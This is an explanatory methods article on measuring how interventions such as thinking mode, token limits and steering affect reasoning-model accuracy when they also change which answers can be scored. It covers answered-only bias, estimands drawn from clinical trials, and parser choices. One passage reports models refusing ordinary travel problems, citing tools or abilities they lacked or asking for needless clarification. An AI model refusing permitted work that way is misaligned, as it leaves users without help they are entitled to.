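# Estimating the effect of an intervention on a reasoning model when it also changes the output format

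## How an intervention can change which answers are scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before giving a final answer in the same stream of text. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are examples, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch that turns the trace on or off. The trace makes the output longer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five small models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1 with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response and the ordinary models 14.4. The reasoning models also used more of their sentences to express doubt about an approach or switch to another.

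To find out what the trace contributes, or to make it shorter or better, researchers change one thing about how the model runs, called the intervention, and compare the model's accuracy on a test with and without it. The intervention may be a prompt that asks for brief reasoning, a cap on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may generate, the thinking switch, or steering, which alters the model's internal activations while it writes. Venhoff and colleagues built a steering vector for backtracking by averaging the activations over passages where the model backtracks and subtracting the average over all their material. Adding the vector during generation made the model backtrack more, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less. The control condition is the model without the intervention, and the treated condition is the model with it. Each test question is an item,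 and each response the model generates to an item is a run.

Any of these interventions can change how many answers there are to grade. A model that backtracks more may be truncated, meaning that it reaches the token limit before giving a final answer. A prompt can change the layout of the output so that the parser (the program or judge that extracts the final answer) no longer recognises the answer. A run has a scorable answer, written S = 1, if it contains a final answer that the scoring rule accepts. The answer rate is the share of runs with S = 1. If the intervention changes the answer rate and the researcher grades only the scorable answers, the accuracy figures with and without it can cover different sets of questions and may differ for that reason alone.

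### Qwen3-8B on GSM8K

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in thinking and non-thinking modes on the 1,319 test items of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Both modes had the same token limit, which covered the whole output, including any reasoning trace. Decoding was greedy, meaning the model always took the most probable next token, so there was no sampling randomness. The two modes were evaluated separately, without item-by-item pairing. At a limit of 512 tokens, the model got 56.9% of the items right in thinking mode and 93.1% in non-thinking mode. With thinking as the treated condition, the effect over all items was a loss of 36.2 percentage points.

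Among runs that finished, however, thinking mode looks better. In thinking mode, 37.4% of runs finished before the limit, and 99.0% of those were correct. In non-thinking mode, 99.7% of runs finished, so accuracy among them must lie between 93.1% and 93.4%. A researcher who discarded truncated runs as technical failures would therefore report that thinking raises accuracy by nearly six points. The truncated thinking runs, 62.6% of the total, were only 31.8% correct, which brings accuracy across all thinking runs down to 56.9% (0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%).

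At 256 tokens the two comparisons differ even more. Accuracy falls to 18.0% in thinking mode and 87.5% in non-thinking mode, which puts thinking 69.5 points lower. Only 1.4% of the thinking runs finish, and all of those are correct. In non-thinking mode, 1,171 runs finish and 1,106 of them (94.4%) are correct. Thinking therefore still leads by 5.6 points among finished runs, about the same as before, although its deficit over all items has nearly doubled. The comparison of finished runs hardly reflects the harm caused by the tighter limit. Thinking is not harmful in itself on this test. With 2,048 tokens it matches non-thinking mode's accuracy, though it uses an average of 744 tokens per item and non-thinking mode uses 153.

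The truncated runs have a score only because the parser could fall back on the last number in the output. Nie and colleagues' parser looked first for a boxed answer, then for the marker that precedes answers in GSM8K, then for the words "Final answer", and took the last number if it found none of these. In an unfinished trace, that number may be an intermediate result, but it is sometimes the right answer. The 56.9% covers every item because of this fallback, and without it thinking-mode accuracy drops below 6%. The paper attributes that drop to the truncated runs, but they cannot explain all of it, since the finished runs alone would contribute 37 points. The stricter rule must also have rejected most of the finished answers, presumably because the model gave them without a marker.

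The same output can have S = 1 under one parser and S = 0 under another. With the fallback, nearly every run was scorable, so the selection came only from the choice to look at finished runs. Under a parser that accepts only completed answers, a run would have S = 1 exactly when it finished. The share of finished runs also depends on the definition of "finished". Nie and colleagues counted a run as finished if it used less than 95% of the limit. If every run that stopped short of the limit counts, the share is 41.3%.

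*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) used the same model and test and varied only the token limit. Accuracy rose from 0.08% at eight tokens to 93.18% at 1,024, while the share of runs that hit the limit fell from 100% to 0.2%. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of runs hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55%, far below the 87.5% that Nie and colleagues recorded for non-thinking mode at the same limit. Response length probably accounts for much of the difference. When they had room to finish, Verma's runs averaged about 290 tokens and those of Nie and colleagues about 150. An answer rate therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt and software, and does not carry over from one study to another just because the model and limit match.

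Verma also ran the model with thinking on and a 256-token limit. Every run hit the limit, with an average of 256 tokens of reasoning and zero tokens of final answer. Accuracy was 8.4%. In a separate test of the parser, Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of outputs and got scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

### Potential outcomes and the causal graph

Statisticians describe such problems with potential outcomes, the results that one unit would give under each condition. Here the unit is an item that the model answers once under greedy decoding. S(0) is 1 if the item gets a scorable answer in the control condition and 0 if it does not, and S(1) is defined likewise for the treated condition. Y(0) and Y(1) record whether the answer in each condition is correct (1) or wrong (0). *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a study of commonsense reasoning in language models,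 uses Y(0) and Y(1) for one item under a control prompt and an intervention prompt. The intervention changes the study's success rate by the share of items that go from wrong to correct minus the share that go from correct to wrong, so a small net change can hide many changes in both directions.

When S(1) = 0, Y(1) has no obvious value, because there is no answer to be right or wrong. Medicine has the same problem, called truncation by death. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) works through a trial of two ways of ventilating patients with lung injury, where the outcome was whether a patient could breathe unaided by day 28. In the trial, 322 of the 431 treated patients survived, as did 277 of the 429 controls. The outcome does not exist for patients who died, and since survival differed between the groups, the survivors in one may not be comparable with the survivors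 in the other.

Coppock (2018), *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, describes this problem in research on discrimination. Election officials replied to 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% from senders with Latino names. The original study also examined whether the name affected how friendly the replies were, but friendliness can't be rated when there is no reply. Comparing only the replies gave a 3.5-point drop in friendliness for Latino names, while counting missing replies as not friendly gave a drop of about 6 points.

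The two ways of handling missing answers correspond to two formulas. Counting a missing answer as wrong gives the all-items effect,

E[S(1)·Y(1)] − E[S(0)·Y(0)],

where E is the average over items and each product is 1 only if the answer is both scorable and correct; it is 0 whenever S is 0. Leaving missing answers out gives the answered-only comparison,

E[Y(1) | S(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | S(0) = 1].

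The vertical bar means "among the items for which". In this second formula, the first average covers the items the model answers in the treated condition, and the second covers those it answers in the control condition. The effect a study should estimate depends on its question, but the answered-only comparison is not, in general, the average effect on any fixed set of items.

A causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects, shows where the problem comes from. Arrows run from the intervention to the reasoning trace, from the trace to the scorable answer S, and from S to the score Y. Item difficulty affects both S and Y, because hard items tend to need longer traces, which hit the limit more often, and because the model gets more of these items wrong when it does answer. A fuller graph would add an arrow from the trace directly to Y, since better reasoning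 can produce a better answer, and one from the intervention directly to S, for a prompt that changes only the layout.

Some evidence supports the arrow from difficulty to S. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of thinking runs on GSM8K finished, but Nie and colleagues recorded no finished runs on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level problems. At 2,048 tokens, thinking-mode accuracy on MATH-500 was 81.4% on the easiest of five levels and 21.6% on the hardest. They attribute the decline to longer traces, though accuracy would presumably fall somewhat with difficulty even if every run finished.

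No arrow connects difficulty with the intervention. Random assignment balances difficulty across conditions on average, and many language-model experiments balance it exactly by running the same items under both conditions. But this balance is guaranteed only for the full set of items. The intervention and difficulty both affect S, which makes S a collider in the causal graph, so the two become associated once a researcher looks only at runs with S = 1. An item whose run finished under a tight limit was probably easy, while one whose run finished with plenty of room could be of any difficulty. Keeping only runs with S = 1 in both conditions therefore compares a mostly easy group of items with a mixed one, however carefully the experimenter assigned the intervention.

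### An example with easy and hard items

This can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a test has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. With or without the intervention, the model answers every easy item and gets 90% of them right, and it is right on 30% of the hard items it answers. The intervention changes only the answer rate on hard items, which falls from 100% to 20%, as it might if traces grew longer under a fixed token limit.

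| Items | Control: answered | Control: correct | Treated: answered | Treated: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (100) | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Hard (100) | 100 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| All (200) | 200 | 120 | 120 | 96 |

In the control condition, the model gets 120 of 200 items right, or 60%. In the treated condition, it answers only 120 items and gets 96 right, or 80%. Accuracy on answered items therefore rises by 20 points. If missing answers are counted as wrong, accuracy over all 200 items falls by 12 points, from 60% to 48%. For each type of item, the model's accuracy when it answers is the same in both conditions.

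The gain comes entirely from a smaller share of hard items among the answered ones. If that share is w, accuracy among answered items is 0.9(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.9 − 0.6w in both conditions. The intervention lowers w from 1/2 to 20/120, or 1/6, so this accuracy rises by 0.6 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 0.20.

In the reverse of this example, the model starts by answering 20% of items, and a higher token limit raises that to 100%. The all-items effect is then a gain of 12 points, while the answered-only comparison shows a loss of 20. A researcher who relied on the answered-only figure would reject a change that gave the model more right answers and made it no worse on any item.

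Equal answer rates do not rule out this problem either. Suppose the control condition yields answers to all the easy items and half the hard ones, while the treated condition yields answers to half the easy items and all the hard ones. Both answer rates are 75%. The control condition scores 105 out of 150 (70%) and the treated condition scores 75 out of 150 (50%), again with no change in accuracy for either type of item. The scores differ because different items drop out, which can't be seen from the overall answer rates.

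The GSM8K result resembles the first case, except that in the constructed example the accuracy on each type of item is known and constant. On GSM8K, thinking may really have helped on the items where it finished, and the published percentages alone are consistent with a range of effects on those items.

### Post-treatment bias

A post-treatment variable is anything the intervention can change before the researcher measures the outcome. S, the length of the trace, and whether the run finished are all post-treatment variables. *Causal Inference* (2017), a statistical review, credits Cochran in 1957 and Rosenbaum in 1984 with showing that adjusting for such a variable as though it were a background characteristic generally biases the estimated effect. The researcher makes the same error by including the variable in a regression or by dropping cases based on its value.

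Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, allowed two exceptions for observational studies, where nobody assigns the treatment. Adjusting for a post-treatment variable may be advisable if it is a plausible stand-in for an important background variable that nobody recorded, such as later test scores for earlier ones. It may also be advisable if the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment should hardly have affected. Even then, Rosenbaum wanted the analyst to check how far the conclusions depend on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable. Neither exception gives much reason to adjust in a language-model experiment, because the experimenter assigns the intervention, can run the same items in both conditions, and can estimate each item's difficulty beforehand.

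In experiments on people, asking questions before the treatment can avoid post-treatment bias but may change how respondents react to the treatment. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. A language model with fixed weights, however, carries nothing over between separate runs, so preliminary runs to measure difficulty don't affect later ones.

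Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give the bias a formula. In their model the outcome depends on the treatment T and on an unmeasured trait u. With S as the variable that decides which cases remain, the comparison among the remaining cases equals

τ + γ · (E[u | T = 1, S = 1] − E[u | T = 0, S = 1]),

where τ is the true effect and γ the strength of the trait's influence on the outcome. The easy-and-hard example fits this exactly. Let u be 1 for a hard item and 0 for an easy one. Then τ is 0 for accuracy when answering, γ is −0.6, and the bracket is 1/6 − 1/2, which gives +0.20. Because γ and the bracket can take either sign and any size, so can the bias. A larger sample does not reduce it. More test items would only give a narrower confidence interval around the wrong number.

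Montgomery and colleagues also produced the bias in an experiment. They showed people a short biography of a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court and told a random group that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Among the 1,182 people who answered the main question, this endorsement lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. They then split the sample by how close people felt to the judge's ideology, which they had measured after the treatment. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.257 among people who felt close and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest, and both estimates were statistically significant. The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge were more conservative in the treated group than in the control group.

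Trained experimenters often make such mistakes. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 and found that 35 conditioned on a post-treatment variable. About a quarter of the 75 dropped cases or selected a subset based on such a variable, as an answered-only comparison does. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, calls explicit adjustment for post-treatment variables "almost always a bad idea" and warns that researchers can also do it unknowingly through how they collect data and define variables. A script that silently skips outputs it cannot parse would be an example.

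Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write in a different Korean style and found that this also changed how often the model answered ambiguous questions about social groups, where the correct response is "unknown". Han declined to use the share of answers that were stereotyped to measure the model's preferences, because the answered items differ between the versions and "which items those are is itself an outcome of the treatment".

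The training also made responses far shorter, and the model volunteered about 22 points fewer of the warnings that Korean rules for investment advice call for. When Han controlled for response length in a regression, the estimated effect of the training on these warnings changed sign. Han discarded that analysis because the training had itself changed the length, and ran a new experiment that assigned response length. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for comparing reasoning in different languages, sets its scoring rules before data collection. A run with an empty trace stays in the analysis under the condition that produced it, and a run that ends in a timeout or truncation without a valid answer counts as a failure.

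## Choosing the effect to estimate

A study that counts timeouts and truncations as failures, as the protocol for comparing languages does, measures how often the model answers correctly under the test conditions. That measure suits some decisions but not others. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. When an intervention changes the answer rate, the same experiment can have several possible estimands, and they can differ in sign.

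The example of easy and hard items shows this if we add a few assumptions. The control condition got 120 of 200 items right, while the treated condition answered only 120 and got 96 right. Suppose that the 80 missing items, all hard, hit the token limit, and that the 20 hard items with an answer are typical of hard items, so the model gets six of them right in either condition. Suppose also that the treated model would have got 48 of the 80 truncated items right with enough tokens to finish, against 24 in the control condition. The longer traces then improve the reasoning on these items but exceed the token limit.

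### Four effects and the decisions they serve

The all-items effect, E[S(1)·Y(1)] − E[S(0)·Y(0)], is a loss of 12 points here. It is relevant to deciding whether to deploy the intervention as it stands, with this token limit and this parser. Estimating it requires no guess about the missing answers, because the product of S and Y has a value for every unit, even where Y alone has none (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024, *Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification*).

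This effect counts missing and wrong answers as equally bad, and a user may disagree. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and a missing answer scores 0, the control condition scores 120 − 80c and the treated condition 96 − 24c. The treated condition is better whenever c exceeds 3/7. A different c gives a different estimand, so the researcher should choose c before seeing the results.

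To learn whether the intervention changes what the model can work out, a researcher needs the forced-answer effect, the difference in accuracy had every run produced an answer:

E[Y(1, s = 1)] − E[Y(0, s = 1)].

Here Y(1, s = 1) is the score in the treated condition when the researcher ensures that an answer exists. In the example, the treated model would then get 144 items right, a gain of 12 points. Together with the 12-point loss over all items, this gain suggests raising the token limit rather than dropping the intervention.

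The forced-answer effect depends on how the researcher obtains the answer. Raising the token limit lets the model finish its reasoning, while demanding an answer at the cut-off tests only the reasoning done so far. On GSM8K, thinking mode had caught up with non-thinking mode by 2,048 tokens, so the effect of thinking is probably close to zero when the limit is high enough. Nie and colleagues also passed truncated traces to a separate non-thinking step with its own token limit, which defines another version of the effect.

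The effect in the always-answered group covers only the items that get a scorable answer in both conditions:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(0) = 1, S(1) = 1].

*Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) gives the same formula for patients who would survive under either treatment. For everyone else, at least one of the two outcomes is undefined. In the example, the corresponding group contains 120 items, the model gets 96 of them right either way, and the effect is zero. The effect in this group is the estimand for a researcher who wants to know whether an intervention changes the answers the model would have given anyway, for instance whether a steering vector meant to shorten traces makes those answers worse.

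The group of items that finish in both modes can be very small. At 256 tokens, only 1.4% of thinking runs on GSM8K finished, so the group could include at most about 18 of the 1,319 items. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises the same concern about trials, where it is unclear what role the group's effect has in a decision if the group is small or empty.

The direct effect is the part of the all-items effect that bypasses the reasoning trace. Let M(0) be the trace that the model writes in the control condition. The direct effect is

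E[S(1, M(0))·Y(1, M(0))] − E[S(0, M(0))·Y(0, M(0))].

The formula applies the intervention but keeps the control trace, so it measures only changes that don't pass through the trace, such as those caused by a prompt's instruction about layout. The remainder, E[S(1)·Y(1)] − E[S(1, M(0))·Y(1, M(0))], is the indirect effect, which does pass through the trace. The two add up to the all-items effect. If the intervention in the example only lengthens the traces, the direct effect is zero and the whole 12-point loss is indirect. The split matters to anyone who reads traces to understand or monitor a model, because the trace can't explain the direct effect.

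### What the answered-only comparison describes

In the same example, the answered-only comparison shows a gain of 20 points, more than any of the four effects. Gonçalves and colleagues write that a causal effect contrasts potential outcomes for the same set of units. The answered-only comparison is not a causal effect in this sense, because it compares two different groups of answers.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the distance between a selected average and the full one. They tested whether a model's answer changes as it should after an edit to its reasoning. For the model GLM-5.3, on 1,000 arithmetic tasks, the share of proper changes was 7.4 points higher among tasks that the model had originally answered correctly than among all tasks. Applied to answering, their formula reads

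E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1),

where Cov is the covariance and Y must have a value for every run, as it does once the researcher has obtained every answer. In the treated condition of the example, accuracy is 80% among answered items and would be 72% over all items, a gap of 8 points. In the control condition the gap is zero because the model answers everything. Those 8 points are the whole difference between the answered-only gain of 20 and the forced-answer gain of 12.

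The accuracy of the answers given is still worth reporting for each condition, because it shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) discusses the medical equivalent, an average over the patients alive at each point, which describes a changing group rather than the course of any one patient. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* aims to estimate such an average, the expected lung function of the surviving members of a group of Swedish twins aged 80 or more. Nie and colleagues found that finished thinking runs were far more accurate than truncated ones, and they propose treating finishing as a sign of a reliable answer. That use is sound because it concerns one condition and involves no claim about how thinking affects accuracy.

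A study that reports results for a selected group should name that group. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes its estimand as conditional on a model first answering a question correctly and later adopting a false answer, and notes that the results do not by themselves give the outcome for all eligible questions.

The answered-only difference equals a causal effect if the intervention never changes whether an item gets an answer. Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025) make the corresponding assumption for a cancer trial in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*. They call it testable because it implies similar survival in the two groups. Different survival rates would refute the assumption. Similar rates don't confirm it, because different items can go unanswered in each condition, as in the earlier example where both answer rates were 75%. A researcher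 can check the assumption item by item with paired runs under greedy decoding.

### The clinical-trial guideline ICH E9(R1)

Researchers running drug trials also have to choose which effect to estimate, called the estimand. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose guidelines regulators in the United States, Europe, China and elsewhere have put into effect, published its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, or E9(R1), in 2019. The addendum covers intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and either change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug, take another one, or die. The addendum lists five strategies for handling these events, each corresponding to a different clinical question.

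| Strategy | In a trial | With a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the measurement whether or not the event occurred | Score the final answer even if the model switched language midway |
| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome, for example by giving death the worst score | Count a truncated run as wrong (all-items effect) |
| Hypothetical | Ask what the outcome would have been without the event | Ask what the run would have scored with an answer (forced-answer effect) |
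| While on treatment | Use only measurements from before the event | Score the last result in the trace before the cut-off |
| Principal stratum | Compare only patients who would avoid the event under either treatment | Compare only items answered in both conditions (always-answered group) |

The treatment policy strategy generally fails for death because no later measurement exists, and it fails for a run that stops without an answer for the same reason. The parser that took the last number from an unfinished trace followed the while-on-treatment strategy. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, object that this strategy specifies only which data to use and does not define the causal effect. The objection applies here too, because the last number depends on both how far the model had got and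 how well it was reasoning.

Pham and colleagues applied four of the strategies, leaving out treatment policy, to a trial that compared a single dose of radiotherapy with several doses in 686 patients whose cancer was pressing on the spinal cord. The outcome was quality of life at eight weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The single-dose group scored 4.0 points lower under the hypothetical strategy, 3.3 lower when death counted as zero, 3.8 lower among estimated always-survivors, and 2.9 lower on average while patients were alive. Every confidence interval included zero. The choice of strategy made little difference in this trial, where the two groups had similar death rates by week eight (38% and 40%). It matters far more on GSM8K with a 512-token limit, which most thinking runs and almost no non-thinking runs reach.

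The analogy with death fails for the hypothetical strategy because a truncated run can be continued. A dead patient has no quality of life to measure, and Pham and colleagues doubt that a scenario without death is well defined in a cancer trial, since nobody can specify how the patients would have avoided dying. With truncation, the researcher can test the hypothetical scenario in a second experiment by raising the limit or requesting an answer from the unfinished trace. Some answers may still be missing, for example if the model repeats itself and never reaches one.

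Hernán and colleagues also object to principal strata. A trial gives each patient only one treatment, so nobody can identify the patients who would survive under both, and estimates of the effect in those patients rest on strong assumptions that even a perfect trial cannot verify. With a language model, researchers can run the same item in both conditions. Under greedy decoding, they observe S(0) and S(1) for every item and can list the always-answered group. But part of the objection remains, because nobody knows in advance whether a new question belongs to that group, so the effect within it gives no direct rule for when to use the intervention.

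They also criticize E9(R1) for taking up intercurrent events before the investigators have fully specified the treatments. A patient who stops a drug because of serious side effects has followed the treatment plan if the plan provides for stopping. Similarly, truncation is part of the intervention if the intervention is "thinking mode with a limit of 512 tokens", but an obstacle to measuring its effect if the intervention is "thinking mode". A researcher who specifies the intervention in that detail has largely chosen between the all-items and forced-answer effects.

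One study may need several strategies. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) describes an estimand that counts treatment-related events as part of the outcome and uses the hypothetical strategy for unrelated ones. Similarly, a researcher could count truncation as a failure when a longer trace causes it, but rerun an item after a server crash.

### Undefined, unread and withheld answers

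A run that was truncated before it reached a conclusion has no answer. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of causal effects via principal stratification when some outcomes are truncated by "death"*, argue that such an outcome is neither censored nor missing, because there is no hidden value. If the parser failed to recognise an answer, however, the answer exists and someone can still read it.

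Medical statisticians record the two cases separately. *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one indicator for whether an HIV patient survived and another for whether the study recorded a survivor's immune-cell count. For a reasoning model, let A = 1 if the output contains a final answer and R = 1 if the parser reads it, so S = A·R. The answer is undefined when A = 0 and unread when A = 1 and R = 0. Counting an unread answer as wrong is right when evaluating a product that will use the same parser, but it is a measurement error when estimating what the model can work out. Verma's comparison of three extraction rules showed that this error can be large.

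An abstention, such as "I cannot answer" or the choice of an "unknown" option, is an answer because the model has finished and the parser has read its output. S is therefore 1 under a rule that accepts abstentions, and Y depends on the item. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, has ambiguous items, for which "unknown" is correct, and items whose text settles the answer, for which it is wrong. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of 1,500 items whose text settled the answer.

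On ambiguous items, BBQ's bias score equals k × (2p − 1), where k is the share of items on which the model names a group and p is the share of those choices that fit the stereotype. A model that abstains more scores closer to zero even if p stays the same. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions about age, steering cut the score from 0.344 to 0.101 while k fell from 97.9% to 65.2%. Dividing the score by k gives 0.35 before steering and 0.15 after, so abstention accounts for only part of the fall, though these two values cover different sets of items. On items whose text settles the answer, a score that excludes abstentions rose slightly, from 0.007 to 0.027.

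The same formula can hide differences between models. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), the model pplx names a person in 8% of ambiguous gender questions, and 81% of those choices fit the stereotype. Kev names a person in 13% of the questions, and 59% of those choices fit the stereotype. Their scores are still close, at 0.05 for pplx and 0.02 for Kev.

A single study often uses different scoring rules for these cases. *Dr. No* (2026), on steering vision-language models to abstain, counts an explicit refusal as an abstention and an unreadable multiple-choice output as a non-abstention. On a separate test judged by a language model, it drops outputs that the judge cannot classify. Accuracy on that test is therefore answered-only, which matters if steering changes how often the judge is undecided. Reporting the shares of correct, wrong, withheld, unread and undefined answers in each condition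 lets readers see such changes.

The table pairs each question with its estimand and a method for estimating it.

| Question | Estimand | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Should this be deployed as it stands? | All-items effect | Run every item in both conditions and count missing answers as wrong |
| Does it change what the model can work out? | Forced-answer effect | Raise the limit, or obtain an answer from each unfinished trace |
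| Does it change answers the model would give anyway? | Effect in the always-answered group | Pair runs by item, or compute bounds where membership is unknown |
| How much of the effect bypasses the trace? | Direct effect | Hold the trace fixed and change the rest (mediation analysis) |
| Does it change whether the model answers? | E[S(1)] − E[S(0)] | Compare answer rates, with undefined, unread and withheld answers listed separately |
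| How far can a user trust an answer that arrives? | E[Y(t) \| S(t) = 1] for the condition t in use; a description, not an effect | Report accuracy among answered runs beside the answer rate |

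## Running the experiment and recording its outputs

Most of these methods start from one set of runs. The researcher runs the same items in both conditions, repeats each item several times, and saves enough of every output to tell later whether it contained an answer and, if not, why. Right-or-wrong scores alone are enough to estimate the all-items effect but not the others, because they don't distinguish truncated runs from wrong answers.

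### Setting up the runs

Before the first run, the researcher should fix the items, the scoring rule, the parser and the token limit. Verma advises writing down all the settings before launch, because a list made afterwards can omit the one that changed the score. The researcher can choose the token limit using a pilot on separate items, unless the limit is itself the intervention. Verma's method is to raise the limit until almost no runs reach it and accuracy stops rising. On GSM8K, going from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of Qwen3-8B's 1,319 answers and lengthened the average output from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, so the higher limit took little extra computation. The pilot needs to cover both conditions, since a limit that suits the control condition may truncate many treated runs.

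Every run should start in a new conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found that earlier yes-or-no verdicts in the same conversation shifted the probability of a "no" on the next item by about five percentage points on average.

Only the intervention should differ between the conditions, so they should all use the same software. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues (2026) in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five inference engines, the programs that run a model. When Verma changed only the routine that computes attention within a single engine, the generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Steering often needs different code from ordinary generation, so the control runs should also use the steering code, with the steering strength set to zero.

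Because of such numerical differences, even greedy decoding does not always reproduce the same text, so it is worth repeating those runs a few times too. A second batch of control runs can be used to check the whole set-up, since comparing two control batches should show no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model.

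### What to log for each run

| Field | What to record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Item, condition, repeat number, random seed | Pairs runs of the same item |
| Token limit and stop reason | The limit, and whether the model ended its output, hit the limit or crashed | Separates finished runs from truncated ones |
| Token counts | Reasoning tokens and answer tokens, separately | Shows which part used up the limit |
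| Trace | Whether a trace exists and whether the model closed it | Shows whether the model reasoned and reached its answer |
| Raw output | The complete text, before any parsing | Allows later rescoring |
| Parsed answer | The answer, and the version of the parser | Makes the score reproducible |
| Result | Correct or not, the output class, and the reason for any failure | Supplies Y and S |

Inference software usually reports the stop reason, so the researcher doesn't have to guess why a run ended. Nie and colleagues had to infer it from the length of each run, so the share of runs they counted as finished depended on the cut-off they chose. Separate token counts for the trace and the answer matter because the two usually share one limit, and the trace can use all of it, as it did in Verma's thinking runs.

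Whether the model produces a reasoning trace is also an outcome of the experiment. A prompt that asks for brief reasoning may lead the model to skip reasoning on some items, and the comparison then mixes shorter traces with missing ones. Some outputs contain opening and closing trace markers with nothing between them, so counting reasoning tokens is a more reliable way to detect a trace than checking for the markers.

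From these fields the researcher can put each output into one of six classes.

| Class | How to recognise it | Is there an answer to score? |
|---|---|---|
| Answered after reasoning | A closed, non-empty trace, then an answer that the parser reads | Yes |
| Answered without reasoning | No trace or an empty one, and an answer that the parser reads | Yes |
| Truncated | The run hit the token limit before a final answer | No, though a lenient parser may still extract something |
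| Refused | The model finished but declined the task or asked a question instead | Only if the scoring rule accepts abstentions |
| Unreadable | The model finished, but the parser finds no answer | Someone has to read the output |
| Degenerate | The output is empty, garbled or stuck repeating itself | No |

"Without reasoning" means only that the model produces no separate reasoning trace. Even in non-thinking mode, Qwen3-8B's answers on GSM8K were long enough to include some working.

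A run that gets stuck repeating itself usually ends at the token limit, so it cannot be distinguished from a truncated run by the stop reason alone. The distinction matters because a higher limit can allow a truncated run to finish but will not help one that is stuck in a loop. Searching for repeated passages near the end of the output will find most of the looping runs.

The log needs a class for refusals. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models the same travel problems as isolated questions and as part of a conversation with a travel assistant. Scores were much lower in the conversations, partly because models refused, often citing a lack of ability or tools, or asked for clarification they did not need. A log without this class would record all of these responses as poor reasoning.

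Models also fail in unexpected ways. On the isolated questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash often wrote Python code instead of solving the problem and scored just over 0.70, while the other models mostly scored between 0.87 and 0.97. Reading a sample of outputs from both conditions before finalizing the classes will reveal such failures.

The log should record each output's class separately from its score. If a lenient parser finds the right number in a truncated trace, the log should show that the run was truncated and that the number was right, so the researcher can count it either way. The same applies when another model grades the outputs. In *PRISM*, a study of steering and harmful tool use, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) recorded outputs as missing rather than safe when the judge gave no valid verdict.

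### How the parser changes the result

Verma had saved the raw text of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K runs with a 512-token limit, which made it possible to see why the three extraction rules gave different scores. Taking the last number in the response gave 1,192 correct answers out of 1,319 (90.37%). Accepting only a number immediately after GSM8K's answer marker gave 1,159 (87.87%), because some responses continued past the marker or stated the final value later. Searching first for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equals sign gave 720 (54.59%), because that rule often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

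The name "strict" can refer to more than one rule. Verma also reports a "strict" accuracy for this model and test, in an experiment on token limits. With a limit of 512 tokens, it was 92.04%, which is higher than the accuracy under any of the three rules here, so either the rule or something else in the set-up was different.

Some evaluations avoid parsing by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters at a fixed position. This method can also fail when the layout changes. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, Verma measured 77.20% accuracy for Qwen3-14B by parsing its written answers, but 21.10%, about the same as guessing, by reading the letter probabilities at the first position after a chat template. Turning on thinking would cause the same problem, since the output would then begin with the reasoning trace.

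Using one parser for both conditions does not make its errors cancel. Let p be the true accuracy, m the share of right answers that the parser scores as wrong, and f the share of wrong answers that it scores as right. The measured accuracy is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

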